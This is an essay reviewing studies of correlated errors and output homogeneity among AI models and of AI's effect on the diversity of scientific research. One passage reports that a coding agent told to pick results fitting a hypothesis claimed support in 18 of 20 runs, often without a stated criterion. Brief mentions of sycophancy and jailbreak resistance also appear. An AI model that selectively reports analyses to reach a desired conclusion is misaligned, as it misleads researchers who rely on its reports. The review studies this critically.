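Two students who have never met will probably both fail the hardest questions on an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the earlier measurements did not allow for this. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and Kim's.)

Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and two unconnected models are each right on 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. Each is right on 60 percent overall, so someone who knew only their accuracy would expect both to be wrong on 16 percent of the questions (0.4 × 0.4). But both are wrong on 25 percent, the average of 1 percent of the easy questions and 49 percent of the hard ones.

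Jo and colleagues corrected for difficulty with a model that psychologists use to analyze exams. It gives the chance that AI model j gets item i right as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the AI model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly success on it depends on ability. Φ turns the sum into a probability. Each answer option was a separate item, so dᵢ also reflects how tempting a particular wrong option is. The team then subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and checked whether the remainders were correlated between models.

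Assuming that all items were equally difficult produced strong correlations between models' errors, like those Kim and Goel had found. Letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations sharply on the same data and turned some slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same falsehood, a question about it would look hard, so shared error is hardest to detect when all the models in the data share it. When the team analyzed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the correlations among these models mostly vanished, and they came back as the team added models from other developers.

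They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. For example, if each question is labeled with the exact list of models that get it right, anyone who knows the label can predict every model's result, so no agreement is left to explain. An analyst therefore has to choose which causes of agreement the baseline should account for, since the data don't determine that choice.

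Jo and colleagues leave open whether there is a monoculture among the models on Helm. On Hugging Face, they found two groups of models that corresponded to developers and model families rather than to skill in particular subjects, and they concluded that some monoculture exists there.

The choice of baseline matters less to someone who only wants to know whether ten models are safer than one. If a question is hard for all ten, they will probably fail together whichever baseline is used, just as most of Condorcet's judges were wrong on the misleading questions.

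The baseline does matter to someone deciding whom to ask next. A human expert may correctly answer a question that is hard only for AI models, but will not help much with one that is hard for everybody. Researchers would need people's answers to the same questions to tell these cases apart, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Jo and colleagues analyze such answers for the two leaderboards.

### Errors in forecasting

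*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that AI models from different companies made similar forecasting errors. It tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

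Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 count as 1.2 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of judges. Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro took that range from earlier research and did not measure it on these questions.

The comparison needs to use the same questions, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlated. Say half the questions turn out yes. Two forecasters give probabilities that average 70 percent when the answer is yes and 30 percent when it is no, and each also has a random error of about 20 points that has nothing to do with the other's. The part of the error that they share has a variance of 0.3², or 0.09, and the part that is their own has a variance of 0.2², or 0.04. The correlation is 0.09/(0.09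 + 0.04), or 0.69, even though all they have in common is that neither can be certain about the future. (The same caution applies to a third dataset from Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well resumes fitted jobs. Their differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.)

Two other results are better evidence that the models shared avoidable errors. First, Metaculus's human forecasters, taken together, had an average squared error of 0.084, while the models' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. So the outcomes could be predicted better than the models predicted them, although the people could revise their forecasts as news came in. Second, all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging the models' forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

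### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Many research tasks, such as thinking of hypotheses, have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 100 open-ended requests based on real user requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.

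When a single model answered the same request more than once, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, used several identical phrases to advertise phone cases.

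Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because two answers to the same request will share a topic and many words even if their ideas differ. They found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained.

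Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had seen two groups of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models, and 80.5 percent compared time to a river, 13.6 percent mentioned a weaver, and the rest used many other images. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, 90 percent used rivers and 3 percent used weaving. "Two clusters" is therefore a bad description, but answers that share one image 80 or 90 percent of the time are hardly more varied than answers that fall into two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute this concentration. Time was one of 12 topics they chose, and its answers turned out to be among the least varied.

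Their strongest objection is that nobody compared the models with people on these requests. People asked for a metaphor about time might also usually say "river". Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do.

### Does similarity predict shared failure?

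Similar answers to open-ended requests matter for error correction only if the same models also get the same questions wrong, since an unoriginal metaphor is not a mistake. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether they do in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how similar 38 models' answers were on Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, then gave the models ten separate tests with known answers and asked each question five times.

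For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and calculated how often both had given the same wrong answer. If the models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate expected by chance is

h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is wrong. The factor h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, which Tieman and Markou estimated from the other 36 models. If each model is wrong 30 percent of the time and h is 0.5, the expected rate is 0.09. An observed rate of 0.20 would then give an excess of 0.12 under the same correction formula as CAPA.

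Similarity in meaning between two models' answers did not predict shared failure. The average excess was 0.14 both for the pairs with the most similar answers and for the pairs with the least similar answers.

A measure based on file compression did better. Compression programs shorten text by finding patterns in it, so two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of answers, then compressed scrambled versions to remove the effect of how often each character occurs. The excess over the scrambled versions was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the most different ones. The relationship had the same direction on all ten tests after they allowed for accuracy and similarity in meaning.

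The relationship was weak, though, with an average correlation of −0.22, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation. Before the correction for scrambled text, models that looked more different failed together slightly more often, so the result depends heavily on that step. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a group of models chosen this way would make better decisions. Their baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers, but not for hard questions that make both models more likely to be wrong, so the average excess does not settle the dispute Jo and colleagues raised.

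### Twenty analyses by the same agent

A multiple-choice question leaves little room for different methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested a longer task. They gave two agents, AI models that can write and run code, data that 73 human teams had already analyzed, and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs.

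| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Estimates that could not rule out zero effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Typical overlap in method between two estimates | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Same conclusion, when told to look for support | not tested | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

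The first three rows use a random sample of 20 human teams. Overlap is the number of choices two analyses share, such as including a particular country, divided by the number of choices that appear in either.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and Claude Code exceeded it. Their figures give weaker support for the claim about Codex, because two of its analyses typically had much more in common than two human ones. Claude Code's advantage came partly from trying many more analyses in each run. Both agents chose from a narrower range of countries than people did, and their methods resembled each other more than either agent's resembled the humans'. Still, neither agent did the same analysis 20 times, the result we would expect if copies of a model simply behaved identically.

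The runs reached consistent conclusions, to about the same degree as the human teams. Because nobody knows the true answer, the experiment shows how much the runs agreed but not how often they were wrong.

Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the instructions. In one version, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Human teams whose members opposed immigration had produced somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams. But the agents' average estimates hardly moved, and the small changes in their conclusions could easily have been due to chance.

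In another version, the researchers told the agent to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but the number of runs in which it claimed support for the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18. In 12 of the 20 runs, its plan had no rule for what would count as support, and it claimed support in at least ten of those 12. Codex was much less affected, so this may not be a general weakness of AI agents.

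A single sentence in the prompt led nearly all of Claude Code's runs to the same conclusion, even though their methods still varied. This is the clearest case of a common cause among copies. If a laboratory gives every copy the same badly worded instructions, a reader who sees 18 analyses agree could easily mistake them for 18 independent pieces of evidence.

### How much copies of one model differ

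Two copies with the same prompt differ only in random sampling, so their errors on any one question are independent. Across many questions their errors are still correlated, and the size of the correlation depends on how much the model's accuracy varies from question to question. Let p be the model's chance of getting a particular question right, and let m be the average of p over all questions. The correlation between two copies' results is

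variance of p / (m(1 − m))

If p is the same for every question, its variance is zero and the copies are independent. If the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, the correlation is 1. Suppose p is 0.9 on 70 percent of the questions and 0.2 on the rest. Then m is 0.69, the variance of p is 0.103, and the correlation is 0.48. In a large group of copies, more than half will be right on 70 percent of the questions, which is barely more than the 69 percent a single copy gets right. Repeated sampling removes the mistakes the model makes occasionally, but not the ones it usually makes.

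To calculate this correlation for a real model, researchers need to ask it the same questions many times and record the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had only one answer from each model to each question. Tieman and Markou asked each question five times, so their data are suitable, but they report only the failures that different models share.

A single model's open-ended answers stayed close in meaning. The average distance between two of its answers was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning. For answers from two different models, the average distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.39 depending on the pair, so the most similar pairs of models gave answers at least as alike as a single model's own.

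Sampling can also be made more random. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, which is supposed to produce more varied text, at a setting that favors unlikely choices, but 61 percent of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues think min-p may not increase variety at all, and found that changing the prompt reliably does. But prompts do not seem to help with every task. According to Kim and colleagues, Wu and others (2024) found that a model's programs varied less than the code it had learned from, and that neither different prompts nor different sampling settings solved the problem.

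Chance has more opportunities to affect the result of a long task. Alizadeh and colleagues also had their agents recalculate 72 published figures from an earlier study. When Codex had the study's methods and results but not its code, some runs matched more than 95 percent of the figures and others almost none. The paper had left out details such as how to treat people who didn't report their income, and different runs made different choices. With the original code, both agents reproduced the figures essentially perfectly. In this task, comparing the results of several copies would have revealed a real uncertainty that could not be seen from a single run.

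There is less evidence about assigned roles. The closest test among these studies is the instruction to believe that immigration reduces support. It seemed to change which countries and statistical methods the agents used, although no single change was large enough to rule out chance. It did not change their estimates. Telling one copy to be a skeptic and another to be an enthusiast may likewise change what they write and how they work more than it changes which mistakes they make.

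None of these studies measures that directly. An experiment could give many copies of one model questions with known answers, vary only the sampling, the prompt or the role, and count how often two copies make the same mistake. Giving the same questions to pairs of different models and pairs of people would show how much more independent a check by a different model or another person is.

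## What happens to research communities that rely on one AI system

An AI model can narrow a field even if all its answers are correct. If most laboratories ask the same model what to study and how to study it, they may all get the same sensible advice, and the approaches it leaves out may go untried. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) compares this danger to that of growing a single crop, which is efficient but allows one pest to ruin the whole harvest.

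Scientists hope that AI will read the literature and suggest hypotheses, supply data that are hard to collect, analyze datasets too large for people, and review papers. Some propose using it in place of human participants in experiments. Messeri and Crockett think scientists will trust AI with this work because it promises to be faster and less biased than human scientists. They warn of two kinds of monoculture.

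A monoculture of knowing develops when researchers favor the questions and methods that suit AI. Social science changed in a similar way when online studies became popular. Researchers asked people about their behavior more often and observed it less, because questionnaires are easy to put on a website. Tools can also spread hidden assumptions. A team that trains an AI tool to estimate people's political views from their writing makes dozens or even hundreds of decisions. Other teams that use the tool accept all those decisions, usually without knowing what they were.

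A monoculture of knowers develops when AI replaces people whose different backgrounds lead them to ask different questions. Longino thought a community needs this variety to notice its own assumptions. An AI model reflects its developers and the text it learned from, but scientists may believe that it has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's.

Messeri and Crockett also expect scientists not to notice the narrowing, and they call this the illusion of exploratory breadth. Suppose psychologists study loneliness by having an AI model analyze millions of social media posts. After a thousand such papers, they may think they have covered the subject, even though none of the papers includes lonely people who never post.

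Messeri and Crockett do not oppose all use of AI in research. They accept that any new tool can create a monoculture, but they expect AI to be worse because it can be used at every stage of research. A better model would not remove the danger, since scientists would rely on it even more. Messeri and Crockett give reasons to expect narrowing but do not measure it. They also do not say how much narrowing is too much, which matters because a field also becomes less varied when it abandons bad methods.

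### A simulated community with one adviser

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) use a simulation to find out when this kind of narrowing does harm. The simulated researchers work on an NK landscape, a problem made of N yes-or-no choices in which the value of each choice depends on K others. Lazer and Friedman's simulated groups worked on the same general kind of problem.

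In their example, teams are developing treatments for a neglected disease. Each team makes 20 choices. Ten of them are computational, such as which program to use to predict a drug's effects. AI cannot help with the other ten, such as how to involve local people in a trial. A strategy's score is the average contribution of its choices:

score = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₂₀)/20

The contribution of choice i, written φᵢ, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that choice and on K others. Fazelpour and colleagues set K to 5 or 9. If K were 0, a team could find the best strategy by optimizing each choice separately. When K is 9, changing one choice also changes the contributions of about nine others, so a team can easily get stuck with a strategy that no single change improves, even though much better ones exist.

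The results also depend on how closely the computational half of the problem is tied to the other half. When K is 9, each choice's contribution depends on that choice and nine others. Modularity is the share of those ten choices that belong to the same half. At a modularity of 1, the halves are separate problems. At 0.7, three of the ten choices are in the other half, so a team cannot tell which program is best without knowing, for example, how it will run its trial.

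The community has 100 agents, each standing for a researcher or a team. Each starts with a random strategy and has the expertise to change only 5, 10 or 15 of the choices. In most of the reported runs, an agent spends 10 percent of rounds looking at its neighbors in a network and copying the most successful one. In the remaining rounds, it either asks the AI or experiments by changing one choice within its expertise. It keeps a change only if its score goes up, and a failed attempt still uses the round.

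The AI finds the highest-scoring agent in the community and recommends that agent's ten computational settings to everyone who asks, ignoring their other ten choices. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared the results with those of identical communities that had no AI.

They measured diversity by counting the choices on which two agents differed, averaging over all pairs, and adding up the averages from every round. Almost every community, with or without AI, ended with all its agents using the same strategy, so the total mostly reflects how long their strategies remained different. The total was 25 percent lower on average in communities with AI.

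Final scores rose reliably only when modularity was at least 0.8 and agents did not ask the AI too often. At 0.7 or below, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use lowered final scores. Yet diversity fell most at high modularity, where the AI was most useful. A loss of diversity therefore does not prove that a community is doing worse, because its members may be agreeing on something good.

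Communities with AI were well ahead in the first ten rounds. They kept a small part of this lead to the end when agents could change only five choices themselves. But when agents could change 15, communities with AI often finished behind those without it, because such capable agents would have found better strategies on their own. Complete networks in Zollman's model are also faster but less accurate.

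### Premature agreement and wasted trials

Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes of the harm, the first of which is premature agreement. In the earlier example of copying, a person who was one step from the best solution copied a neighbor's worse one and got stuck. An AI that recommends the current leader's settings can make the whole community get stuck at once, because those settings are better than what most agents have but worse than what some of them would have found.

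The second cause is wasted trials. For example, one program might predict a drug's effects well for hospital patients, while another might predict them well for people in remote villages.

| | Hospital program | Village program |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial in a hospital** | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Trial in villages** | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The leading team runs its trial in a hospital, so the AI recommends the hospital program to everybody. A team working in villages tries that program, sees that its score would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and keeps its own, but it has lost a round. If it asks the AI again before either team has changed anything, it will get the same useless advice.

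In the simulation, agents experiment in 90 percent of rounds when they have no AI. At the heaviest AI use, they ask the AI in 79 percent of rounds and experiment in only 11 percent, so they discover fewer good strategies for their neighbors to copy.

### Randomized and personalized advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies that other researchers had proposed. The randomized AI picks one of the ten best agents each time someone asks and recommends that agent's computational choices. The personalized AI recommends the one change to the asker's ten computational choices that would raise the asker's score most.

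| Advice | Halves nearly separate | Halves closely tied | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps if use is light or moderate | Little or no help, harmful if use is heavy | Falls |
| Randomized | Helps even if use is heavy | Little or no help, harmful if use is heavy | Falls |
| Personalized | Helps, but less than it could | Helps substantially | Holds steady or rises slightly if use is light |

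Randomizing the advice reduces premature agreement, because agents no longer all receive the same settings. It does not prevent wasted trials, because the village team might get the settings of a different leading team, which are no more likely to suit a village. Personalized advice addresses both problems by giving the hospital team and the village team different recommendations that each can use.

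The personalized AI also suggests smaller steps than the uniform one, which might have explained its success. To test this, the team built another version that copies all ten settings from whichever other agent's settings would work best with the asker's remaining choices. This version also did much better than the uniform AI, so fitting the advice to the asker helps even when the recommended change is large.

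When the two halves were completely separate, the randomized AI did slightly better than the personalized one. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest two reasons. An agent that is always advised to take the best next step can end up at a nearby solution that is good but not the best. Agents also used too many rounds on the computational half, which left too few for the other half. Results improved when the AI could recommend two changes at once, and improved markedly when agents concentrated their own experiments on the choices AI could not help with. A field whose AI is good at data analysis might likewise gain by assigning more people to fieldwork.

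The comparison favors personalized advice, however, because the uniform AI has information only about who is in the lead, while the personalized AI has exact information about how each possible change would affect the asker's score. Advice based on that much information ought to help. Fazelpour and colleagues call the design highly idealized. They also tried a version that sometimes recommends a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But a real AI system would have to learn each laboratory's circumstances, many of which nobody has written down, and its mistakes might not be random.

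### What the simulation assumes

The simulated agents always know whether a change has improved their strategy, so bad advice wastes only one round. Real researchers often ask for help because they can't judge the matter themselves. They might accept bad advice and build on it for years, so the simulation probably understates the harm. The simulated AI also has no false beliefs to spread, unlike real language models, whose shared errors researchers have measured. All the agents have equal access to the AI and don't compete for credit, so they have no incentive like Kitcher's prize to try neglected strategies.

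The simulation represents people who take advice from AI. Its agents start in different places, have different expertise and do half of the work without AI. If copies of one model did all the research, they might lack this initial variety, and the results could be quite different.

### Sixteen copies search a map

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes an experiment on groups made up only of copies of one model. It repeated Mason and Watts's map search, replacing the 16 people with 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. The experiment used Mason and Watts's eight networks and 60 new maps, each with 101 by 101 squares and payoffs from 0 to 100. In each of 15 rounds, every copy chose a square after seeing all the earlier choices and payoffs of its three neighbors.

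The copies made 7,680 first moves, and 7,677 of them were to the exact center of the map. Sixteen players could have tested 16 different squares in the first round, but they nearly always all tested the same one. The prompt described each copy as one of several players in a network but gave no instructions about where to start.

He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the copies to choose their first square at random. This raised the average payoff over the game by 9.44 points, while the difference between the best and worst network shapes was less than 3 points. The shape of the network had no detectable effect until they added the sentence. Copies in networks with shorter paths then earned more, as people had in the original experiment.

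The team also tested two statistical programs that estimate the map from the payoffs seen so far and choose the most promising square.

| | Copies, usual prompt | Copies, random first move | Statistical programs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices within 3 squares of a neighbor's last choice | 77% | 86% | 74–75% | 54% |
| Average distance between players in the last round | 2–3 squares | 2–3 squares | 2–3 squares | 10 squares |
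| Correlation between a player's copying and payoff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.69 |
| Games in which someone found a payoff of at least 99 | 25–54% | 62–76% | 91–99% | different maps |

He and colleagues call the first row the copying rate and conclude that the copies imitated their neighbors more than people did. Some of this may not be imitation, because players who have all found the same good spot and stay there also count as copying. For this reason, the statistical programs score about 75 percent even though they have no rule for copying.

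The statistical programs became just as concentrated as the language models and nearly always found the peak. So the copies' problem was that they often gathered in the wrong place, not simply that they gathered. The third row suggests a reason. Following neighbors was associated with high payoffs for the people and the statistical programs, but much less so for the copies, which may have moved toward other players without paying enough attention to how well those players were doing.

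This result comes from one model with one basic prompt and a simple task, and newer models may behave differently. The human groups also searched different maps, so their payoffs are not comparable with the copies'. He and colleagues do not claim that prompts generally matter more than networks. Network shape does seem to matter for AI agents in some tasks. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), cites a 2025 study by Shen and others in which moderately sparse networks of language-model agents did best.

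The identical first moves are nevertheless a clear example of lost diversity of pursuit. The copies started in the same place because they were the same model with almost the same prompt. Nobody had asked them to coordinate, and they had not yet exchanged information. A laboratory that asked 16 copies to propose a first experiment might get the same proposal from every copy. On a map, one sentence in the prompt fixes this, because a program can easily pick a square at random. Choosing an experiment at random is harder, because somebody first has to list the possible experiments.

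### AI use and the range of published research

Publication records can show whether researchers who use AI work on a narrower range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues published the largest study of this, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, in *Nature* in 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to judge from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and when they checked its labels against those of human experts, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, 0.75 percent of the total.

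Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. AI projects had smaller teams, averaging 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other projects. Having fewer people on each project is a small sign of what Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture of knowers.

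Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with embeddings, which place papers on similar subjects close together. They took 1,000 AI papers from a field, found their center and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 other papers and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. It was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields.

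Hao and colleagues found that the clustering of AI papers was related to the amount of data available on a topic, but had almost nothing to do with the topic's funding or earlier popularity. This fits the prediction of a monoculture of knowing, in which scientists choose topics where their tools work best.

Hao and colleagues also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier paper cite each other. Ten papers that cite one study form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20 percent. Engagement was 22 percent lower around AI papers, which in this example would leave seven linked pairs instead of nine. They read this as a sign of crowded topics in which researchers ignore one another. If they are right, this is bad for self-correction, because researchers can't criticize work they don't read.

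Another explanation is that AI papers often provide tools. A method for recognizing cells in images might attract citations from cancer researchers and botanists, who have no reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues' own data give this some support, since the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46 percent more ground than those citing other papers.

### Did AI cause the narrowing?

A reader who works at Google DeepMind, an AI company, raised that last finding in the comments on Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter. He also objected that the program that identified AI papers looked for shared vocabulary such as "neural network", and papers that share vocabulary will tend to lie close together in the space used to measure range. He added that scientists use AI where it suits the problem, and such problems may already cover a narrower area. His job gives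 him an interest in the matter, but these objections are reasonable. Another reader complained that the study's definition of AI includes decades-old statistical methods such as logistic regression.

Farrell replied that he reads the study as a claim about how scientists currently use AI, not about how AI must affect discovery. Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

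A more basic problem is that the 4.63 percent figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Papers that use telescopes surely cover fewer topics than papers that don't, but the telescope did not make science narrower. AI narrows science as a whole only if it draws researchers away from other topics. The career advantages might lead them to switch, but the comparison does not show that they have.

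The career advantages may be partly an artifact of how Hao and colleagues count AI users. Their career analysis counts a scientist as an AI user if she has published any AI paper. If AI papers were scattered at random, someone with ten papers would have a 7 percent chance of having written at least one, and someone with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance. Productive scientists would then be more likely to be counted as AI users even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this concern but does not rule it out.

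The study also provides little evidence about reliance on one system. The most common methods it covers include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which researchers usually train for a particular task on their own data. Large language models appear only in the last few years, and Hao and colleagues call that part of their analysis preliminary.

A second study, *When AI Meets Science* (2026), found the same pattern with a different measure. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics is 20 percentage points higher among papers that use AI than among other papers. Papers that reported other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported none. This makes it less likely that AI papers look concentrated merely because they name a method, but it still doesn't show that AI led researchers to change topics.

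To see how AI affects research communities, researchers have to follow whole fields over time. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much papers differed in their words and technical terms before and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The variety of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In the health and life sciences, it was already declining and then fell considerably faster. Much of the similarity between papers came from their format rather than their topics. We would expect the faster decline if language models were narrowing those fields, but the timing alone does not prove that they are, and this explanation would not account for the lack of change in physics and mathematics.

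Medicine also stands out in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which covers 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. It reports that AI at first widened the range of knowledge in medicine and later narrowed it. It also reports a loss of null findings, or negative results, which in its model greatly reduces what the field knows overall. Journals already publish too few null findings, so AI would be worsening an existing obstacle to self-correction.

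When the same study asked scientists to judge research ideas written by AI, they were most willing to adopt the ones that resembled their own. This preference would keep scientists from all converging on one idea, much as personalized advice did in the simulation, but would also make each of them less likely to try something new.

AI can also lead scientists into neglected areas. The reader from Google DeepMind mentioned a study of AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes. The study, which the company helped pay for, found that AlphaFold had helped researchers determine the structures of proteins in less-studied areas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which the effect depends on how capable the AI is. Weak or moderately good AI makes familiar subjects easier to work on, so scientists work on them more. They take on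 more novel research only when AI is good enough. If Gans is right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found with older methods may not continue with more capable ones.

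## Ways to organize AI researchers so that they catch each other's errors

Someone who runs a group of copies of an AI model chooses projects for all of them, like Kitcher's imaginary monarch, whereas a scientist who asks a model for advice still chooses her own. The person running the copies can assign half of them to an unpopular theory without offering a prize, and can decide when they read each other's results, but can't make their mistakes differ just by telling them to.

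### Assigning copies to different approaches

AI models often repeat themselves if nobody directs them. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite a study in which about 95 percent of 4,000 research ideas from AI models were duplicates.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of assignment with nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The copies had to find a way to train a strong AI model using a weaker model's answers, which are often wrong. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23.

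Each copy got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as examining the strong model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example received. The copies shared their findings and code on a forum, and after five days their best method scored 0.97. A second team of nine got no directions and soon settled on a few ideas. It made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it still scored almost three times as high as the people had. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the difference.

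A larger test, from August 2026, found no benefit from starting with human ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 train a small model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven started with one idea per team from a human safety researcher, and seven started with a different human idea for each copy. All three kinds of team did about equally well, with the teams without human ideas slightly ahead.

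The variety did not last. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured how evenly the teams used them. At first, the teams with five ideas were as varied as if they had used 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 for the teams with one shared idea. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team used the equivalent of 1.3 families.

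The copies could see a leaderboard of every method tried so far, and their instructions let them drop a human idea once something else clearly worked better. The assignment therefore determined only where they started. Kitcher's monarch would have kept some chemists on guesswork even while X-rays looked better, and a planner who wants lasting variety probably also has to keep some researchers on methods that look worse. It is less clear whether she should want that variety, since Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely their copies explored and how well they did.

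She could also limit what the copies tell each other, or give each one different information, as the personalized adviser did in the simulated community. Stopping all communication seems to go too far. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run aimed at sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong), the copies closed 17.1 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3 percent with the forum. But there was only one run with the forum and one without, and we can learn little from them about delaying communication, which is closer to what helped Zollman's simulated scientists.

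### Why nobody can assign different errors

Giving copies of one model different tasks helps them catch a shared mistake only if one of the tasks turns up something that conflicts with it. A planner can assign one copy to test a town's water and another to test the food, but she can't tell a copy to avoid a particular mistake unless she already knows about it, in which case she could correct it herself. A copy also has trouble finding the mistake by itself, because it checks its work with the same weights that produced the mistake.

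A group made up of copies of the best model could also include models trained by other companies. Their errors would overlap less than those of copies, but they would still overlap, and the added models would be less accurate than the best one. Suppose the best model is right on 80 percent of questions and is joined by two equally accurate models, with all three making errors independently. If the added models are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 82.6 percent of the time. If they are each right only 60 percent of the time, the vote is right 74.4 percent of the time, which is worse than trusting the best model alone. Even with fully independent errors, the added models must each be right more than two thirds of the time for the vote to beat the best model.

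### Debate among copies and among different models

In a typical AI debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) credits Du and others with introducing the method in 2023, and says that of the reasons reported for its gains, mixing different models has helped most consistently. Two other tests from 2026 had much less encouraging results for mixing.

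*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten AI agents, five from each of two small models, that debated for three rounds. On a set of hard knowledge questions, debate lowered the accuracy of a team combining Meta's Llama with Mistral's Ministral by 14.0 percentage points. Accuracy fell less, by 10.8 points, when each agent reconsidered its answer alone. Under debate, the share of questions that at least one member of this team got right fell from 73.5 to 65.5 percent, so agents who had the right answer were giving it up. Agents in mixed teams gave in to each other about as often as agents in single-model teams did. Debate also cost more than reconsidering alone because it used two to three times as much text.

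A team that uses different models starts with some independent answers, but debate can eliminate them before anyone counts the votes, much like in the marble game.

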